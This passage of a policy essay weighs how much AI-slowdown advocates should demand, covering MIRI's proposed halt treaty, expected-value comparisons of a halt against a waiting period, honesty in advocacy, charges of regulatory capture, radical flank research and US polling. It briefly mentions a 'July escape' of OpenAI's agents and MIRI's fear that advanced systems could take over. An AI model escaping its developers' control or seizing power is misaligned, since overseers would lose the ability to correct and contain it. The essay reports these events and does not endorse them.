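Kokotajlo defended the plan in Axios' *First look*, saying it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. America's compute advantage may help or hinder such a deal. Anthropic, describing two scenarios for 2028, argued that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it kept that advantage. But the larger the advantage, the more the United States would give up by accepting a tie.

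### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has drafted a treaty that would halt AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI where it was safe. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, however long that took.

MIRI thinks lesser steps would fail because they still end in superhuman AI, which it expects to cause human extinction by default. A one-year delay helps only if a year is enough to solve alignment. Plan A allows more time but relies on AI as capable as the best human experts to do much of the work, and MIRI thinks such AI might already be too dangerous to build. The treaty restricts research as well as training, because better methods would eventually let people build dangerous AI with less compute.

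A halt would avoid some of Plan A's bargaining problems, since the countries would not have to keep agreeing on how far to raise a ceiling. But China might object to a treaty that left American companies ahead indefinitely, and both countries would give up the medical and economic benefits of better AI for an unknown number of years. Someone who thinks alignment will take a decade of work with advanced AI would prefer Plan A's gradual approach, while someone who thinks those systems could take over would prefer to stop before building them.

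## How much to ask for: being taken seriously or being effective

MIRI's treaty would slow AI far more than a 60-day waiting period would, but governments are much less likely to adopt it. Anyone campaigning for slower AI development faces a similar trade-off. A modest demand may win enough votes and still fail to prevent a disaster. If campaigners ask for enough to prevent one, politicians may dismiss them as cranks and ignore their smaller suggestions as well.

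### The trade-off in numbers

One way to compare two demands is to multiply each one's chance of adoption by the share of the risk it would remove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a long international halt would remove 60% of the risk of catastrophe and has a 3% chance of adoption, while a short waiting period would remove 5% of the risk and has a 30% chance. On average, asking for the halt would remove 0.03 × 60% = 1.8% of the risk, and asking for the waiting period would remove 0.30 × 5% = 1.5%.

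The halt comes out slightly ahead, but it would fall behind if its chance of adoption were below 2.5%. Nobody can forecast politics well enough to tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance, so two people who agree about the danger could easily choose different demands.

The calculation also treats the two measures as unconnected. If a waiting period became law, officials would learn how to audit companies, and a stronger measure might become easier to pass. Suppose the halt then had a 10% chance of following. Asking for the waiting period first would be worth

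0.30 × (0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 5) = 3.15 points

which is well ahead of 1.8. But politicians might instead feel that they had dealt with AI and move on. The waiting period would then be worth only its original 1.5 points, and the halt would have no chance at all. The same is true if the halt would come too late to help, which is a serious possibility if AI can do all AI research by 2027.

Campaigners can also ask for both. The table shows how the result depends on what each demand does to the other.

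| What campaigners ask for | Chance of the halt | Chance of the waiting period if the halt fails | Average share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt only | 3% | None | 1.8% |
| Waiting period only | None | 30% | 1.5% |
| Both, with no effect on each other | 3% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Both, and the waiting period helps the halt | 6% | 30% | 5.0% |
| Both, and the waiting period mostly replaces the halt | 0.3% | 30% | 1.7% |
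| Both, and the halt discredits the waiting period | 3% | 10% | 2.3% |

Asking for both is better than asking only for the halt unless demanding the waiting period cuts the halt's chances by more than about five-sixths. For someone who thinks a halt has only a 0.5% chance, asking for the waiting period alone is still worth 1.5 points, but also demanding a halt would reduce the total to 0.8 if it cut the waiting period's chances to 10%.

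### How a modest law can block a stronger one

A law's wording can determine whether it is a first step toward stronger rules or a substitute for them. If Congress combined the Great American AI Act's override of state laws with weak safety rules, supporters of California's SB 27 could find the result worse than no federal law. A federal minimum that states may exceed, which Amodei now favours, would not override the California bill.

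A law can also allow for a longer wait later. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days substantially without going back to Congress. If a law fixed the wait at 14 days, supporters would have to win a second vote to extend it, and by then the companies might have organised against them.

### Different demands, different beliefs

Some people ask for less than a pause because they oppose one, not because they are compromising. Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. None of these depends on whether a pause is politically feasible, so better odds in Congress would not change his mind. He would presumably put the benefit of a halt far below 60 points, or even below zero if it let China take the lead.

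The AI Futures Project wants a pause but also supports weaker measures. In the project's response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland called the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He endorsed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also accepted that government should be able to block models, despite "many huge problems" with that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. If talks with China failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, the project would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

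MIRI and PauseAI put the halt first. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all UN members banning the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. An international agency would approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI wanted individual countries to pause immediately, but did not expect any country to keep up a pause alone for long.

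This demand has become more drastic over time, although the limit itself has not changed. In March 2023, when GPT-4 was new, such a rule would have blocked only the next generation of models. By late 2026 companies had built models several generations beyond GPT-4, and the same rule would stop nearly all frontier training. Campaigners may therefore find a fixed limit harder to win every year, but if they keep raising it, they may never stop anything.

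The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving questioned whether a strong demand needs to wait for governments. In August 2026, *The Pacing of the Frontier* quoted his view that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be doing capabilities research, because the situation had become so dangerous. Irving thought that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to follow. The post did not go that far, but after the July escape its author had become much less confident that Irving was wrong.

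### Whether advocates should say what they really want

Some advocates think it is dishonest to ask for less than they believe is necessary. Connor Leahy, who has long opposed building more powerful AI, and his co-author Gabe made this case in a post aimed at their allies. They had met many people who wanted AI progress to stop but thought stopping was infeasible, so they promoted something milder and kept quiet about their real view. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every public statement is true, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs.

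Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many safety researchers publicly endorsed these policies. According to Leahy and Gabe, opponents of a halt then cited the endorsements as evidence that a halt was an extreme idea with little expert support.

Experts can stay silent because other experts are silent. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts privately favour a halt but only 5 say so. A government official who asks around will conclude that supporting a halt is a fringe position, and the other 55 supporters will see a good reason to stay quiet. If all 60 spoke at the same time, none of them would look extreme. Leahy and Gabe wanted funders, safety researchers and company leaders to speak out together in roughly this way.

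Several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most of the silent experts agreed with Leahy and Gabe, and feared that people would treat genuine disagreement as dishonesty. A reader with experience in animal advocacy thought that other social movements would have achieved nothing if they had refused to compromise.

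The minimum-wage comparison is a good defence of asking for less, but not of hiding the larger goal. A more sympathetic reader gave an example from Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator asked about this and mentioned jobs, Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". A senator who knew only that answer could easily have underestimated the danger Altman had described.

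Advocates can be both candid and moderate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, signed the cautious July letter and also published a rough estimate of a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Lifland supported parts of Amodei's plan while explaining why they would not be enough. Such candour makes it harder for lawmakers to pass a weak bill and treat the problem as solved. It may also lose votes, because a legislator who would accept a waiting period might refuse if its supporters described it as a step towards a halt.

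### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors to comply with. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, even though the plan rejected a pause.

Sacks had already attacked the September proposals, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

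People outside the policy debate have similar suspicions. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) said it would be "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if its competitors paused while its own billions in revenue kept coming in. A full pause could help whichever company was ahead, because that company would keep its customers while its rivals could not overtake it.

Other measures would affect competition differently. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on compliance, the cost would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for a startup that takes in $50 million. Sacks objected on similar grounds to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the compute behind leading models, so the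 rules would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories.

This is a fair objection to a rule that relies on compute alone. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would be a poor solution because better training methods could let very capable models fall below it. SB 27 avoids the problem by covering only companies that also spend at least $1 billion a year on research, which exempts startups.

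Anthropic's six-week delay needed nobody's approval, which partly answers Sacks's question about permission. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and one that agrees with its rivals to slow down together risks an antitrust case. A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that the rule would make people safer. Lawmakers can judge whether the rule would do so by looking at what it does and whom it covers.

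The charge matters when choosing what to ask for because Amodei faced it despite his moderation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". If critics fight a waiting period as hard as they would fight a halt, asking for less gains little. In the earlier example, a waiting period with a 10% chance of adoption would be worth only 0.5 points. But Sacks does not speak for every legislator, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly supported the September essay.

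### Experiments on radical and moderate groups

A strong demand might help a modest one even if it fails, by making the modest one look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative if people dislike the radicals and blame the moderates for belonging to the same movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities with 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about an activist group whose aims and methods varied at random, and then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

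In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group. The figures for aims are simple averages across the two kinds of method, and the experiments used different scales.

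| What participants read about the first group | Support for the moderate animal rights group | Support for the moderate climate group |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful methods | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical methods | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate aims | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical aims | 5.15 | 71.5 |

Radical methods increased support for the moderates in both experiments. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. But the increase in support was small, at about one-seventh of a standard deviation. A random participant who had read about radical methods had only about a 54% chance of supporting the moderates more strongly than a random participant who had read about peaceful methods.

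Radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderates, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animals for food.

These experiments weaken the case for the idea that a call to halt AI makes a compute cap look moderate. Radical methods produced the contrast in the experiments, whereas MIRI and PauseAI stand out mainly for their demands. Property damage would be a terrible way to exploit the finding, because people could get hurt and radical methods also reduced support for the groups that used them.

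The experiments are only a rough guide to AI policy. Participants judged unfamiliar groups, whereas legislators compare bills and listen to lobbyists. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which probably strengthened the contrast. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the moderates and radicals were really the same, and opponents of AI regulation have an obvious reason to try this.

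Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two Australian studies, one of them with 178 psychology students. The studies found that disruptive protests could alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence that the protests reduced support for climate action.

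### Evidence from real climate campaigns

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blockading the M25, the motorway around London. *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023) reports data from a nationally representative survey of the same people before and after the blockade, used to test whether the protest increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. The whole country could see the news, so the survey had no comparable group that had missed it, and another event that week might have changed people's views.

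In their 2026 review of the research, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty wrote that surveys around real events had supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

Berglund and colleagues also studied Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. The group received far more press coverage than larger organisations such as Greenpeace. It did not turn the public against the government's climate targets, and it helped force politicians to discuss new oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand. But much of the coverage was hostile. The *Daily Mail* called the activists "eco-zealots" in 792 of the 2,506 articles that mentioned the group over two years. An unpopular group can apparently get a specific demand onto the political agenda, but it has little control over how newspapers portray it.

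The effect may also depend on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used a language model to rate attitudes in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments.

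When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, news articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than otherwise expected. Comments were also more favourable on left-leaning news sites, but less favourable on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods, the only clear effect was that comments on left-leaning sites were less favourable. A radical campaign might therefore help moderates with people who already sympathise but hurt them with the people whose votes they still need.

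### What Americans tell pollsters

In the United States, concern about AI crosses party lines. In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how fast AI was developing, and 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 percentage points. If about 800 respondents were Republicans, the margin for them would be close to 5 points, so the Republican majority is likely but not certain.

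Someone who says AI is moving too fast may not support a law to slow it down. They might want companies to be more careful but distrust the government to make them. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. This suggests that the argument about falling behind China may be less persuasive to voters than to policymakers in Washington.

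The answers also depend on what pollsters ask. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that another poll, earlier in September, found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The two surveys asked different groups of people, and the 14-point gap is larger than chance alone would normally produce.

Support for a complete stop appears weaker. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published that same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. PauseAI's 2024 proposal, however, cited surveys in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. Opinion could have changed since then, but both findings could also be right, because a worried person might accept a pause when the only other option is to reject it, yet choose a slowdown when the survey offers one. A temporary pause is also easier to support than a permanent stop.

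Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But a voter could oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots and medical tools. These polls are more encouraging for pacing, or for a ban on superintelligence alone, than for a halt to all frontier development.

Public opinion does not automatically become law. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. That may help bills that would slow AI to pass, but Trump has opposed slowing it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

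### What followed the demands of 2023 to 2026

No major laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter. But later that year, the British government hosted the first AI safety summit, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. The letter may have encouraged some of this, but public interest in AI was growing rapidly anyway after the release of ChatGPT.

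Those promises were the kind of moderate step that Leahy and Gabe feared would replace a halt. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders used them to demand a halt. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quoted their companies' commitments and told them to "stand by your words". He warned that the Senate would act if they did not. The promises strengthened his argument but did not produce the pause he wanted. Altman still intended to release Astra soon, even though OpenAI had just rated it a critical cybersecurity risk.

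The October 2025 statement against superintelligence has had few visible results in law. California's SB 11, which would impose a moratorium, reached the state legislature only in December 2026. Fourteen months is a short time for such a large demand, so the limited results are weak evidence about whether the statement was a mistake.

Much more happened after the cautious letter of July 2026. Within seven weeks, researchers had published detailed designs for slowing AI, and Amodei had called for companies to slow down. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. SB 27 followed in December.

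The timing suggests that the letter's modest wording had limited influence on the proposals that appeared around the same time. Senators Schiff and Banks had submitted their antitrust amendment 15 days before the letter, and the AI Kill Switch Act was already before the House. The Institute for Progress published its 23 recommendations nine days after the letter, so it had almost certainly started work on them before the letter appeared. The escape of OpenAI's agents and the faster progress of AI also gave politicians reasons to act that did not depend on anyone's wording.

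The text's vagueness probably did attract signatures. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence. He has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Thomas, who puts the chance of disaster at 40%, signed the same text. He considered it close to the best text that such a broad consensus could produce, but found the passage on how to use the extra time "a little vague". He would have listed independent audits, better tools for understanding what happens inside models, and preparations against biological attacks.

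Strong wording can attract signatures too, since the 2025 statement had almost 65,000. The July letter's advantage was that its signatories included senior staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, who could ask for tools to slow AI much more easily than they could call for a ban on their employers' main project. But the letter committed them to very little, and other people filled in what it left out. In a letter demanding an immediate pause, Sanders described the July letter as a call for a "pause button", though many of its signatories had not asked for an immediate pause.

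Nobody knows how many of the letter's signatories would have signed a more specific text, or whether the louder calls for a halt made the letter easier or harder to sign. A survey experiment could answer a narrower version of the second question. Researchers could ask one group about a compute cap alone and another group about the same cap after they had read a proposal for a halt. Higher support for the cap in the second group would mean that the stronger demand was helping the modest one, while lower support would give moderate campaigners a reason to distance themselves from calls for a halt.
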